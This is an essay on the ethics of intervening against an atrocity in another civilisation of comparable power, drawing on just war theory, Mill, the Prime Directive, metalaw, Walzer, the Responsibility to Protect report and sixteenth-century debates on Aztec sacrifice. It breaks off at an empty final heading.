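# The ethics of intervening in another civilisation of comparable technology

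## What comparable power changes about interference

The ethical problem arises when one civilisation learns that another, about as advanced and well armed as itself, is killing or enslaving people on a large scale. Interference might stop this, but it might also start a war that destroys both civilisations, including the victims. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about when one state may use force to protect people inside another, and a few jurists and scientists have asked how intelligent species should treat each other. They often assume that one party is stronger, so many of their arguments need adjusting when the two are equals.

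Suppose two civilisations, A and B, live on neighbouring planets, with five billion people each. Each has enough nuclear weapons to kill most of the other's population, and hides enough of them to retaliate after a surprise attack. B's government has begun to exterminate a minority of thirty million. It kills about 100,000 a week, so none will be left in six years. A's government has satellite pictures, intercepted orders and refugee testimony, and has no serious doubt about what is happening. B's government says it will treat any interference as an act of war.

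### Terms and conditions

A civilisation is a self-governing society, or group of societies, with its own institutions and values. A and B have comparable power: each could do the other devastating harm, and neither could count on winning without heavy losses. An atrocity is large-scale killing, expulsion, enslavement or torture of people who have done nothing to forfeit their protection, and B's campaign is clearly one. Intervention is deliberate interference in another civilisation's affairs without its government's consent, by force or other means. A would be intervening if it bombed the camps, jammed B's military communications or smuggled people out. Armed intervention is intervention that uses military force to protect people from their own rulers or from others. Non-interference is the rule that outsiders should leave each civilisation to run its own affairs.

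A general war is an all-out war between powers of comparable strength. In deciding whether to intervene, A should weigh the added risk of such a war, which is the chance of general war if it intervenes minus the chance if it does not, because heavily armed neighbours may end up fighting anyway. If the chance of general war over the next decade is 3% without an intervention and 8% with one, the intervention adds five percentage points of risk, not eight.

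As far as anyone knows, no two civilisations of comparable technology have met, so the only real cases to reason from are states of similar strength. Fear of retaliation should work between planets much as it does between nuclear-armed states, because it depends on weapons. Other reasoning carries over badly because it relies on things that states have and two civilisations might not: a common species, plenty of people who speak each other's languages, and shared institutions where third parties can put pressure on them.

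Distance also matters. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) points out that exchanging messages with a planet 50 light years away takes a century, and that such delays may make interstellar war too hard to organise. If B were that far from A, news of the first killings would arrive some 44 years after the last of the minority had died. The dilemma therefore arises between neighbours. Neighbours with separate origins would probably not be equals, because humans have had radio for only about a century and, as Baum and colleagues reason, any other species humans come across has most likely had far longer to develop. Colonies of a single species, or blocs of states on one planet, are more likely to be evenly matched. They also most resemble states, so the comparison with states is less strained than it first looks.

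Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is permissible, usually sets six conditions.

- Just cause: the other side is doing a wrong grave enough to warrant war.
- Right intention: the government fights to end that wrong, and not for territory, revenge or advantage.
- Right authority: whoever starts the war has the standing to do so.
- Last resort: no milder means has a reasonable chance of working.
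- Reasonable prospects: the war is likely enough to achieve its aim.
- Proportionality: the harm the war does is not excessive in relation to the harm it prevents.

B's arsenal strongly affects whether A's war would have reasonable prospects of success and whether it would be proportionate, because the harm the war does includes the harm B does in reply. The arsenal doesn't affect whether extermination gives A a just cause for war.

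A's government must first judge whether B still has a right to run its own affairs, given what its rulers are doing. If it does, there is no case for force, however many lives it might save. If it does not, A must estimate how many of the minority an intervention would save and how much it would add to the risk of general war, then judge whether the lives outweigh the risk. Even if they do, A must decide how much danger its own people must accept for the sake of outsiders. Finally, it must consider what it could do short of war. All these judgements start from a presumption against interfering, and two famous versions of that presumption differ on whom it protects.

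### The Prime Directive and Mill

The better-known version is the Prime Directive of the *Star Trek* films and television series. It forbids officers of Starfleet, the exploration and defence service of a union of planets called the Federation, to interfere with other societies. Scriptwriters have handled the rule loosely for decades, but a fairly full text appeared on screen in "First Con-tact", an episode of the animated series *Prodigy* released on 13 January 2022. Memory Alpha, a fan-written encyclopedia, transcribes two sections of it.

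Section 1 covers any civilisation that "has not achieved a commensurate level of technological and/or societal development". Officers may not identify themselves to such a society, mention space or other worlds to it, or interfere with its "social, cultural, or technological development". Section 2 covers societies that have reached that level or already know about other worlds. Officers must study such a society's traditions, laws and culture before they engage with it, and must respect its restrictions once they have diplomatic relations. The ban on interference in this section names only "the social development of said planet".

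People who remember the Prime Directive as a rule about primitive planets are therefore mostly right. Between equals, it no longer requires secrecy or bans affecting the other side's technology, but it still bans meddling with how the other society runs itself. An older wording, which a prop-maker for the film *Star Trek Into Darkness* adapted from a role-playing game, shows why the emphasis falls on weaker societies. It counts as interference "introducing superior knowledge, strength, or technology" to a world that cannot handle them wisely, a provision that does not apply to B.

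The series does have cases between great powers. Memory Alpha notes that Starfleet could not interfere in the purely internal side of a civil war in the Klingon Empire, which knew all about other worlds. The nearest match to A and B is a 1991 episode, summarised in Memory Alpha's *Ensign Ro (episode)*. Forty years before the episode, the Cardassian Empire, which now has a peace treaty with the Federation, annexed the planet Bajor. It tortured Bajor's people and drove many of them out, and the Federation did not intervene. Captain Picard tells a Bajoran exile, Keeve Falor, that these events were sad but took place inside Cardassian borders. Keeve replies that such a rule must be very convenient, since it lets the Federation ignore those "who suffer behind a line on a map". Later an admiral orders Picard to abandon a Bajoran ship to Cardassian warships, this time citing the treaty.

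Keeve has a point about equals in particular. A strong power that leaves a weak society alone gives up something it could easily have taken, which is at least some evidence of principle. But if it leaves an equally strong society alone, outsiders cannot tell whether it respects borders or fears warships, because both motives would lead to the same conduct, and the officials concerned may not know either.

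In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the rule against intervention binds "members of an equal community of nations, like Christian Europe", but does not protect peoples he called barbarian. He thought that morality between nations depends on reciprocity, and that nobody could count on barbarians to reciprocate. He also thought that conquest by a more advanced people might do them good, as he believed Roman rule had done in Gaul and Spain. In his view, such peoples had no rights as nations except a right to treatment that would help them become nations.

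Mill asked whether outsiders may help the people of another civilised nation overthrow their own rulers, and answered, "as a general rule, No". He thought outsiders could seldom be confident that even a successful intervention would benefit the people concerned. The only test he trusted of a people's readiness for free government was whether enough of them to win were "willing to brave labour and danger for their liberation". He argued that people who had not passed this test would lose any liberty foreign soldiers gave them, because they did not care about it enough to defend it. Mill considered the objection that nobody learns the virtues of a free people while enslaved. He granted that this would settle the matter if intervention really did make people free, but he doubted that it would.

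Mill's argument about liberty is serious, but it fits B's minority badly. Thirty million people among five billion cannot win by courage alone. They want B's government to stop killing them; they are not asking A to give them a parliament. A people that fails Mill's test ordinarily stays unfree and may try again in a generation, but this minority will have no next generation. The argument does cast doubt on a more ambitious project, in which A topples B's government and builds a new one.

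Mill allowed some exceptions to non-intervention even between civilised nations, including countering another power's intervention. He argued that the rule has to bind everyone, because if despots ignore it while free states keep it, only the wrong side gets help. Intervention to enforce non-intervention is therefore "always rightful, always moral, if not always prudent". His example was the Hungarian revolt against Austria, which Russian troops helped to crush in 1849. He thought Britain should not have joined the revolt, but could rightly have warned Russia that if Russia helped Austria, Britain would help Hungary. Britain alone might have had to hold back for its own safety, but he thought Britain and France together could have done it.

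That qualification is the part of the essay closest to A's predicament. For Mill, Russia's interference gave Britain the right to act, and Russia's strength excused Britain from acting alone without cancelling that right. *Star Trek* has a similar exception. On the planet Neural, Captain Kirk arms one side of a local conflict because the Klingons have secretly armed the other. In a later story, a Captain Jameson arms rival factions on Mordan IV to keep them balanced, and the result is decades of civil war. Mill's exception doesn't directly help A, since no third power is assisting B's government, but it would become relevant if one did.

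Mill's colonial premise is harder to defend. He had worked for the East India Company for most of his career, and the peoples he had in mind included those of India and Algeria, then held by British and French armies. Indian rulers had been making treaties with Europeans for centuries, so it is hard to see what his claim about reciprocity rested on. A more serious problem is that the party that stands to gain from a conquest also decides who counts as barbarian. Grant Babcock, who introduced extracts from the essay for Libertarianism.org, calls Mill's restriction regrettable, but it deserves stronger criticism.

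The crime of B's camps belongs to its government and those who carry out its orders. It may give A grounds to stop the killing, but it does not strip B's five billion people of their standing. People in A who have seen pictures of the camps will readily conclude that B is not a civilised society and that the usual rules no longer apply. A government that reasons this way has returned to Mill's category of barbarians, even if it uses another name.

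### Metalaw

Mill and the fictional drafters of the Prime Directive both write as the party who decides. Metalaw is an attempt to improve on this by proposing rules for relations between any intelligent species that all of them could accept in principle. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, traces it to the American space lawyer Andrew Haley, who coined the word in 1956. Haley thought the ordinary Golden Rule too human, because people who treated aliens as people like to be treated might injure or kill them. He replaced it with "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them."

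Freitas noted that learning how another species wants to be treated requires contact, which may itself do damage. This hardly matters for A and B, because they already know each other. Their problem is that B's government wants A not to intervene while B's minority wants rescue, and Haley's rule contains no method for deciding who speaks for B. Such division is normal in cases of mass killing. Baum and colleagues mention it as a complication for their own scenarios, noting that an alien society may be as divided as humanity, with factions pursuing different aims.

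The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan turned the idea into eleven rules, which Freitas lists from most to least important. Six of them are relevant to A's choice.

| Rank | Rule | Bearing on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No species has to follow a rule when doing so would amount to suicide | A may refuse any duty likely to destroy it |
| 4 | Every species has a right of self-determination | B's government has grounds to object |
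| 5 | Species must avoid acts that harm another species | An attack on B would breach this |
| 7 | Every species may defend itself against harm from another | B may fight back |
| 8 | Preserving one species comes before developing another | Protects the minority only if it is a separate species |
| 11 | Helping another species is an ethical principle, not a legal one | A has a moral reason to help and no legal duty |

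The rules strongly favour leaving B alone because they bind and protect only whole species. B's minority belongs to the same species as its killers, so it is not a party to the rules, and none of the eleven forbids a species to slaughter part of itself. If the minority were a second species on the same planet, B's majority would be breaking the rule against harm, and the minority could lawfully resist. Even then, A would have no right to defend the minority, since the rules mention only self-defence. It is hard to believe that the standing of thirty million people should depend on whether they are a separate species.

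Michael Bohlander's *Metalaw* makes the fullest attack on the attempt to write universal rules. Bohlander, a professor of international criminal law who has served as an international judge, thinks the debate is premature because only humans have taken part in it, so every supposedly universal rule is a human guess. Fasan derived his rules from Kant's categorical imperative, the test of whether one could will a principle as a law for everyone, but Kant refused to treat that test as a basis for the Golden Rule. Bohlander also thinks it naive to expect advanced species to be decent because they are rational, since Nazi Germany had excellent scientists and used them very efficiently.

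His logical objection is that Haley's rule cancels itself out, because if each side must defer to the other's wishes, neither may insist on its own. As a general claim this seems too strong, since two parties who want different things for themselves can often both have them. The objection does succeed when both sets of wishes concern the same act. Bohlander adapts an example from Patricia Sterns, in which humans have fought a war beside an alien ally whose custom is to enslave and eat the defeated. The ally wants the humans to join in, the humans want to be excused, and Haley's rule supports both requests.

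Fasan's rules have a similar problem. The highest-ranked rule forbids demanding the impossible, and Bohlander suggests that this could include the morally impossible. A could then say that standing by during an extermination is morally impossible for it, and B could say the same about submitting to foreign orders. Bohlander adds that the rules on self-defence and on preserving one's own species might together permit one species to wipe out another.

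A court or some other higher authority would normally settle such disputes, but metalaw has none. This is the most serious of Bohlander's objections in A's case, and equality makes it worse. The stronger of two unequal parties can impose its reading of the rules, justly or not, but equals have to bargain or go to war. Bohlander regards negotiated compromise as the only workable course short of conflict, and he faults the metalaw writers for having so little to offer on it. However, it is far from clear what an acceptable compromise between A and B on extermination would look like.

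The theologian Ted Peters at least starts from the relative standing of the civilisations involved. In *The Peer ETI Slice*, he recommends that humans treat a peer species as free and equal, trade with it on that footing, limit their intrusion into its environment, and draw on the principles people already use to maintain justice and peace on Earth. This is a sensible default for dealing with equals, but A's difficulty is that B's government has brought justice and peace into conflict.

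### Two civilisations that care about everyone

Seth Baum's 2010 paper *Universalist Ethics in Extraterrestrial Encounter* gives reason to doubt that better values on both sides would remove the problem. Baum considers meetings in which one or both civilisations hold a universalist ethics, and argues that the outcome depends both on those ethics and on the two civilisations' relative ability to destroy each other. A universalist civilisation gives equal weight to whatever it values, wherever it occurs, and tries to bring about the greatest total. If it values life, for example, it counts a life abroad the same as one at home.

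The outcomes in Baum's paper range from one civilisation destroying the other to both racing to be the first to commit suicide. A much stronger universalist civilisation might destroy a weaker one if it concluded that the weaker one was making poor use of its planet and that a replacement would produce more of what matters. The race could arise if A values pleasant experience and finds that B's people are capable of far more of it, while B values flourishing ecosystems and finds that A looks after them better. If room and resources are limited, each has a reason to remove itself for the other's benefit, and to do so first. Baum argues that this follows from a consistent wish to maximise value, but hardly any real government would act on that reasoning.

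When one side is far more advanced, Baum and colleagues expect contact to go however that side wishes, so the weaker side's values make little difference. Between A and B, neither set of values can settle the outcome alone, and much depends on what each side believes about the other's values. A universalist A would also have more reason to attack than a selfish one, since a selfish government would not care about B's minority. In their summary of the 2011 paper, Baum and colleagues suggest that aliens might likewise attack humanity out of an altruistic desire to protect the rest of the galaxy from it. Humans would be unlikely to recognise this as altruism. B's government will not recognise A's altruism either, and will plan on that basis.

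### Which reasons for non-interference survive

The sources give at least five reasons for leaving other civilisations alone, and equality affects them very differently.

The objection about cultural disruption weakens the most. The fear is that a society will collapse on meeting a more powerful one, and Freitas mentions the cargo cults of New Guinea, whose followers came to expect spirits to deliver Western goods. He also reports the view of the historian William McNeill, who thought contact may have no drastic effects if people remain free to accept or reject what the newcomers bring, but expected their civilisation to end if they have no choice, as in a physical confrontation. B has that freedom, since it can ban A's broadcasts, copy A's machines and ignore A's philosophers. An invasion would take the freedom away, but the main objection would then be to the invasion itself, not to cultural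 disruption.

The objection from domination also weakens, though less than one might think. The history of empire is the best argument against letting powerful societies rescue others, but A could not run B as a colony. A does, however, have a permanent interest in B's weakness, which a great power seldom has toward a small and distant society. Arming B's minority or breaking up B's territory would serve A militarily whether or not it saved anyone. This makes the requirement of right intention harder to meet and much harder to prove, and B's government will cite the rivalry to its own people and to everyone else.

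An outsider who does not understand a society may misread what it sees or make matters worse, which is why Section 2 of the Prime Directive requires study before any engagement. Comparable technology helps somewhat, because A has satellites, can intercept messages, and knows from its own experience how a modern state organises a large operation. But a capable opponent can also hide and forge evidence. Memory Alpha recounts how, in "Ensign Ro", the Cardassians stage an attack on a Federation colony and let the Bajorans take the blame, hoping that someone in Starfleet will be gullible enough to solve their Bajoran problem for them. An admiral believes the deception. The story is fictional, but real governments have staged attacks too. So A probably understands B's society better than an explorer understands a remote planet, but has more reason to distrust any particular piece of evidence. Mistakes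 are also far more dangerous, since B can retaliate if A attacks it in error.

If B's people have a right to govern themselves, they would have it even if they were much weaker than A. Fasan's rules reflect this by giving all species equal rights, and Mill's essay is wrong to make the right depend on how advanced a people is. Comparable power does change the practical case for a general rule against intervention. If A claims permission to use force whenever it judges B's conduct bad enough, B will claim the same permission toward A and have the means to act on it. With no court above them, each would be the judge in its own case. This is Mill's point about reciprocity without its colonial assumptions, and it gives A a strong reason to want any exception kept narrow and easy to recognise.

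It does not show that there should be no exception. Self-determination belongs to a people, and B's rulers are killing some of the people in whose name they claim it. Another page of Memory Alpha lists helping a society escape a natural disaster as interference under the Prime Directive, unless the society has warp drive and has formally asked for aid. That condition is workable for an earthquake, but no government formally asks for help against itself. Comparable power does not settle how grave an atrocity must be before the rulers lose the rule's protection.

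Fear of retaliation is the reason that grows substantially when power is comparable. It barely matters when the other society is weak, but with B it may outweigh everything else. It is a moral reason as well as a selfish one, because a general war would kill A's children, B citizens who had no part in the killing, and most likely the minority itself. Unlike the other four reasons, it protects B equally whether its government is innocent or guilty, and a government can get more of this protection by building more weapons. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 but took no such action against Russia over Chechnya later that year, although the victims' claim to help was no weaker there. Nuclear weapons are almost certainly part of the explanation.

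If A holds back because B has a right to govern itself, it should avoid most kinds of interference, even gentle ones. If its reason is that B might launch its missiles, it need only avoid acts that make a launch more likely. In that case A can still shelter refugees, publish what it knows and refuse to sell B anything useful to the killing, wherever such steps add little to the risk. A should be honest about which reason it is acting on, because a government that is afraid but says it is respectful will tend to stop looking for the safer things it could do.

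## Judging whether an atrocity overrides self-rule

If A holds back out of respect for B's self-government, A has to know what B's rulers could do to forfeit that respect. In just war theory, this is the question of just cause. Answers differ mainly over whether the right of self-rule protects a community with a shared history or the individuals who live in it.

### Walzer's presumption and Luban's reply

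Walzer (1980) made the best-known case for a community's self-rule in *The Moral Standing of States*, a reply to four critics who thought that his earlier book, *Just and Unjust Wars*, sheltered tyrants. He argued that foreigners must presume a "fit" between a community and its government, meaning that the rulers govern in line with the people's traditions and are not just a gang serving itself. In his view, foreigners owe any historic community this presumption out of respect, and they also know too little about its history, loyalties and resentments to judge for themselves. He inferred that citizens would resist an invader, because people generally value their own community, and he based the ban on invasion on this expected resistance.

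The presumption protects bad governments as well as good ones. Walzer thought that people living under a tyrant are free to rebel, but that this does not make foreigners free to rebel for them. In Nicaragua, the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign in 1978 and won a second in 1979. In between, they broadened their alliance, which required them to commit to the kind of government they would set up. One of Walzer's critics thought that outsiders should have rescued them in 1978. Walzer answered that a rescue would have cut this bargaining short and let the intervening state decide who ruled Nicaragua.

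Walzer allowed three exceptions to non-intervention. Outsiders may help a nation inside a larger state once it is in active revolt, and they may enter a civil war to offset another power's intervention, as Mill also thought. They may also intervene when a government is massacring or enslaving its own people, and in 1980 he added the expulsion of very large numbers of people. He thought India could justify its 1971 war in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, by the millions of refugees as easily as by the tens of thousands of murders. When a government does such things, he argued, outsiders should assume either that it does not fit the community it governs or that there is no community for it to fit.

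B's campaign clearly falls under the exception for massacre, but Walzer's explanation of that exception doesn't apply well to B. The minority makes up 0.6% of B's people, and the other 99.4% may find that their government suits them very well. Some may even prefer it because of the killing. Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, is unsure what Walzer means by "fit", which seems to be the standard of legitimacy at one point and something that even an illegitimate state can have at another. A simpler explanation for B is that a government loses its claim to speak for people it is exterminating, whatever the rest of the population thinks of it.

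That gives A a just cause, but a narrow one. Most of B's five billion people would still resist an invasion, and they still have the kind of community that Walzer wanted to protect. A may aim to stop the killing, but it has no right to redraw B's borders, and it may remove B's rulers only if it cannot stop the killing otherwise.

Luban (1980), in *The Romance of the Nation State*, thought that Walzer had accepted a nationalist myth that obscures the repression inside real states. Luban began with "socially basic" rights, which people must have before they can enjoy any others. These include security against killing, torture and assault, and the means of subsistence, such as food, shelter and healthy water. He held that outsiders have a just cause for war against a government that violates these rights, as long as the war would be proportionate. Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral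 Legitimacy of States*, quotes Luban's picture of a medium-sized dictatorship with a few score executions, a few hundred tortures and a few thousand political imprisonments a year. Walzer would class this as ordinary oppression, but Luban questioned how people and government could form a union when the jails were so full.

Luban also rejected the claim about ignorance. He pointed out that foreigners can consult scholars, travellers, expatriates and spies, and asked, "why presume we are ignorant?" He is right about the kind of facts A needs, since A can understand an order to fill a camp without understanding B's history. The claim is more plausible for judgements about what a whole population wants, which even specialists get wrong. Walzer mentions Iran, where the revolution against the Shah was unexpected.

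Walzer's stronger objection concerns who would do the judging. He argues that a right settles who gets to decide, and under Luban's theory the decision would in practice fall to officials of foreign states. This is a serious objection between equals, because each needs the other's exceptions to be narrow. If a few hundred cases of torture a year were enough to justify war, A and B could probably each find a pretext in the other's prisons at any time. With a threshold as high as extermination, they would have fewer pretexts, but many people whom Luban would let outsiders rescue would be left without help. Mueller prefers a middle position drawn from the philosopher John Rawls, which allows criticism and sanctions early and reserves force for severe cases in which they have failed. All of these views would permit the rescue of B's minority.

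### Where the threshold lies

Governments wanted a more definite standard for intervening after outsiders failed to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994 and NATO fought over Kosovo in 1999 without the approval of the UN Security Council. Canada then set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, a panel of twelve, to look for common ground. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), recognises two just causes for intervention: large-scale loss of life, and large-scale "ethnic cleansing", whether by killing, forced expulsion, terror or rape.

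The loss of life may come from a government's deliberate acts, its neglect or the collapse of the state, and the Commission did not require genocidal intent. Outsiders may act before the killing starts if they have clear evidence that it is coming. The Commission declined to put a number on "large scale". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* calls all such thresholds inherently vague, which could cause real trouble in a borderline case, but 100,000 deaths a week is clearly large scale.

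The Commission deliberately left out lesser wrongs. Systematic racial discrimination, the imprisonment of political opponents and the military overthrow of an elected government may all call for sanctions, but none of them justifies a war to protect people. An ousted government may ask foreign armies for help, and a state may rescue its own citizens abroad, but the Commission thought existing self-defence law covered both.

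The table shows which wrongs would count as a just cause for armed intervention. The entries for Luban on expulsion and slavery follow from his list of basic rights.

| What a government does to its own people | Walzer | Luban | The Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills them on a large scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starves them on a large scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expels very large numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
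| Enslaves them without mass killing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tortures a few hundred opponents a year | No | Yes | No |
| Overthrows their elected leaders | No | No | No |

Walzer and the Commission disagree about slavery. If B enslaved its thirty million without killing or expelling them, Walzer would see a just cause, because slaves take no part in any self-determination that an intervention could interrupt. The Commission ruled out war over human rights violations that fall short of killing or ethnic cleansing, which seems to leave the slaves without rescue. Its co-chairs acknowledged that some members wanted a wider threshold and others a narrower one, and that the text reflected what they all thought politically achievable. A civilisation deciding for itself does not need that compromise, and Walzer's answer is better.

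The Commission thought force against a major power would probably fail the test of reasonable prospects, but it did not think the victims of such a power had a weaker cause.

### When accounts conflict

A also has to establish what is actually happening. The Commission warned that the parties to a crisis will put out competing versions of events, often to mislead outsiders. It thought that a universally respected and impartial body outside government would ideally report the facts. The Red Cross was the obvious candidate, but it refuses the role because its work depends on staying out of political decisions. So the Commission recommended using reports that UN agencies, independent organisations and sometimes journalists prepare in the normal course of their work. These have the advantage of not being written to start or prevent a war. Where time allows, the UN could also send a special fact-finding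 mission and consult well-placed witnesses.

A and B have no United Nations and perhaps no neutral third party, but A can still look for several kinds of evidence that would not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose A starts by giving the extermination a 5% chance of being real, then obtains satellite pictures, intercepted orders and refugee testimony, each ten times as likely to turn up if the extermination is real as if it is not. If the three are independent, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1,000:19, a probability of about 98%. If a single exile organisation supplied all three, they may count as only one item, which would put the probability at about 34%.

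People who take propaganda for evidence have often missed a connection between the witness and those who want intervention. In October 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, a fifteen-year-old Kuwaiti who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told a group of American congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and it helped build support for war. She turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington, and a public relations firm had helped prepare her testimony. Later investigators could not substantiate it. Iraqi soldiers really had murdered civilians in Kuwait, so the general accusation was true even though this story was false. There were warning signs at the time, because nobody could identify the witness and check her account, and the people presenting her wanted a war.

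Too much suspicion of atrocity reports is also dangerous. German troops killed more than 5,000 civilians in Belgium in 1914, and Allied propagandists exaggerated these crimes. When the exaggerations were exposed, many people dismissed the real crimes too, and some assumed the first reports of the Holocaust were also exaggerated.

B's government may also admit the deaths but deny that they amount to an atrocity. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, mass killing often happens during a rebellion or civil war, and Sudan's government described its campaign in Darfur as counter-insurgency. A should look at who is dying and where, because a government fighting rebels has no reason to kill infants in districts without fighting.

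A can ask B to admit inspectors. A refusal would be some evidence of an atrocity, but less than a weak state's refusal would be, because great powers rarely let a rival's officials into sensitive areas even when they have nothing to hide. If there is a third party that B distrusts less, offering that party's inspectors instead would be a better test.

### When the killers think they are right

B might hide nothing and proudly explain its conduct to A. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a novella about such a case, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), partly to illustrate his views on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true.

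In the story *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human starship meets a crystalline species whose parents may spawn a hundred children each and eat about ninety-nine of them. The children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest and scream while the adults eat them. The species' ancestors kept their young together in pens and could not feed them all. A tribe did better if it thinned out everyone's offspring, so tribes punished parents who spared their own. Honour, friendship and loyalty then evolved from the emotions behind this practice, and the aliens' word for "good" literally means eating children. They now have the technology to prevent the surplus births but choose not to use it, because they regard the sacrifice as the central truth of life.

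The crew, who call the aliens Babyeaters, want to stop them from eating their children because the children are conscious and do not want to die. Before the crew decide anything, their leader, Akon, asks whether anyone has a plausible interpretation of the evidence in which the aliens do not do this. Nobody does, unless the whole archive the aliens sent is fiction.

Akon's question is a good safeguard against mistaking an unfamiliar custom for an atrocity. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead relatives as part of mourning, and a distant observer who saw only the bodies might have reported a massacre. Accounts that make this kind of mistake dwell on how shocking the acts are and never identify a living person who resisted or tried to escape. Walzer thought that even outsiders who know little about a culture can assume that people being killed, enslaved or driven out object.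 In the Babyeaters' case, the crew do not have to assume this, because they have recordings of the children protesting.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had made this too easy. In the comments on the novelist Peter Watts's post *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, one refused to believe that the crew could have interpreted an entire alien archive correctly, or could know what the experience is like for a creature made of crystal. Another replied that a good enough translation is a premise of the story. The objection would be strong if two separately evolved species really met, but it has little force between states or colonies of one species, whose members have good reason to think they suffer in much the same way.

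The humans could beat the Babyeaters, whose most important technology is about ten times weaker than theirs. Then the Superhappies arrive, a third species far stronger than either. They have abolished suffering among themselves, and they see human childhood roughly as the humans see Babyeater childhood. Human children feel pain, embarrassment and heartbreak without having chosen to, and adults tolerate this for the sake of values that the Superhappies do not share. The Superhappies propose to alter the Babyeaters so that they eat only young that are not yet conscious, and to alter the humans so that they no longer suffer. The Superhappies think fairness also requires each species to take on some of the others' values, so they would acquire art and humour, and humans would start eating infants that are not conscious. In one of the story's two endings, humanity submits. In the other, the crew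 destroy the star of a human colony to cut off the route to the rest of humanity, killing fifteen billion people.

Walzer had imagined a similar case in 1980, in which Algeria has a repressive religious regime with deep roots in the country's culture, and Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would have no sense of loss. Walzer was certain that the Swedes should not use it, because the Algerians value their own religion and politics, and no foreign valuation can override that. His argument is a reason to oppose what the Superhappies want to do to humanity. It does not rule out intervening against the Babyeaters, because they are massacring their children and Walzer's Algerians are not.

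Even so, the humans and the Superhappies reason in much the same way. Both argue that the children are suffering and object to it, and that the approval of adults does not excuse it. The most important difference is that most human children grow up and can then judge for themselves whether a life with some pain in it was worth having, while an eaten child never can. The adult Babyeaters who defend the practice are the one in a hundred who survived it, so their agreement is very weak evidence. In six years B's government will be able to point to the same sort of agreement, because the people who objected most will be dead.

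No civilisation in the story faces an equal. The humans are considering what to do about the weaker Babyeaters when they find that a stronger species is considering what to do about them. If the Babyeaters had been as strong as the humans, the humans would have had just as good a cause to intervene, but the Babyeaters would have thought that they had one too. A few Babyeater stories feature monsters who multiply like bacteria, do not eat their children and have to be exterminated. Two equally strong sides might have attacked at once, and persuasion would not have been a safe alternative for the humans. The ship's psychologist warns that Babyeaters convinced of their guilt would exterminate themselves, because they have no concept of forgiveness.

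### Relativism, realism and the victims' wishes

Relativists hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to some set of standards, usually a society's, so that eating children may be right for Babyeaters and wrong for humans. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that relativism does not support the common conclusion that outsiders should leave such practices alone, because the claim that no society should interfere with another is itself meant to hold for every society. If A's standards require it to rescue people from extermination, a consistent relativist has to accept that, by those standards, A should. But under relativism A cannot claim that B's government is mistaken by a standard B is bound to accept. A relativist also has trouble saying what B's standards are, since the minority hardly shares the government's view of the camps.

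Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so a realist in A can say that B's government is wrong. But B's officials may be equally confident realists, and realism alone does not settle which of them is right. A realist who remembers how many confident societies have been wrong also has to allow that the Superhappies might be right about human pain. And someone can be right about morality without having any authority to enforce it, which was Walzer's complaint about Luban.

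The story is also compatible with the view that the two species are not really disagreeing. If "good" refers to eating children in one language and to something else in the other, both species may be saying true things about different subjects. They would still want incompatible things, and no argument would reconcile them. That would make the conflict harder to end, but it would not weaken the humans' reasons for acting, because they would care about the children as much as before.

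Relying on the victims' own wishes avoids most of these difficulties. A needs no theory of morality to find out that people in the camps want to get out. This approach has most trouble with victims who accept their fate, perhaps because they were raised to think of it as an honour. Spanish theologians had to consider that possibility in the sixteenth century.

### Human sacrifice in Mexico

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, lectured in 1539 on whether Spain had any right to rule the peoples of the Americas. He rejected most of the usual arguments, including the claim that Christians could make war on the Indians to punish their sins against nature. But he thought that rulers could use force, even without the pope's permission, to defend innocent people from human sacrifice. He added that this held even if all the Indians consented to the rite and wanted no Spanish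 help, because they had no right to hand themselves or their children over to death.

At Valladolid in 1550 and 1551, the humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used the same argument to defend a conquest that had already happened. He counted the rescue of sacrificial victims among the justifications for Spain's wars, and claimed that there had been 20,000 victims a year in Mexico. Bartolomé de las Casas, a former bishop of Chiapas, was replying more to Sepúlveda than to Vitoria. He accepted that the innocent had a claim to protection, but objected that a war would be the greater evil because it would kill far more innocent people than the sacrifices did. He also denied that there were even fifty victims a year, and said that the Spaniards had sacrificed more people to their goddess Greed every year than the Indians had to their gods in a century.

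Both men had a stake in the numbers. Archaeologists have since found hundreds of skulls from a single rack in the Aztec capital, so the practice was real and substantial, but nobody has confirmed anything like Sepúlveda's figure. Las Casas's comparison does not depend on the exact number. Central Mexico lost most of its people in the century after the conquest. Most died in epidemics that the Spaniards had not intended, but war and forced labour also killed many. His comparison concerns proportionality and does not refute Vitoria's just cause. It is also harder for a rescuer to answer when the other side can strike back, since the rescuer's own people may die too.

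Las Casas also argued that the Indians' beliefs excused them for carrying out the sacrifices. He said they were trying to honour God with the most precious thing they had, as their priests and ancestors had taught them, and nobody could expect them to stop on the word of armed strangers. This does weaken any case for punishing them, but a rescuer need not show that the attacker is to blame. Bystanders may restrain a delirious man with a knife even if he believes he is fighting devils. If B's officials think of the extermination as a sacred duty, they may deserve less hatred, but the minority has the same claim to help. A should also expect such officials to give way less readily under pressure than officials who kill for convenience.

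### Whether the victims must agree

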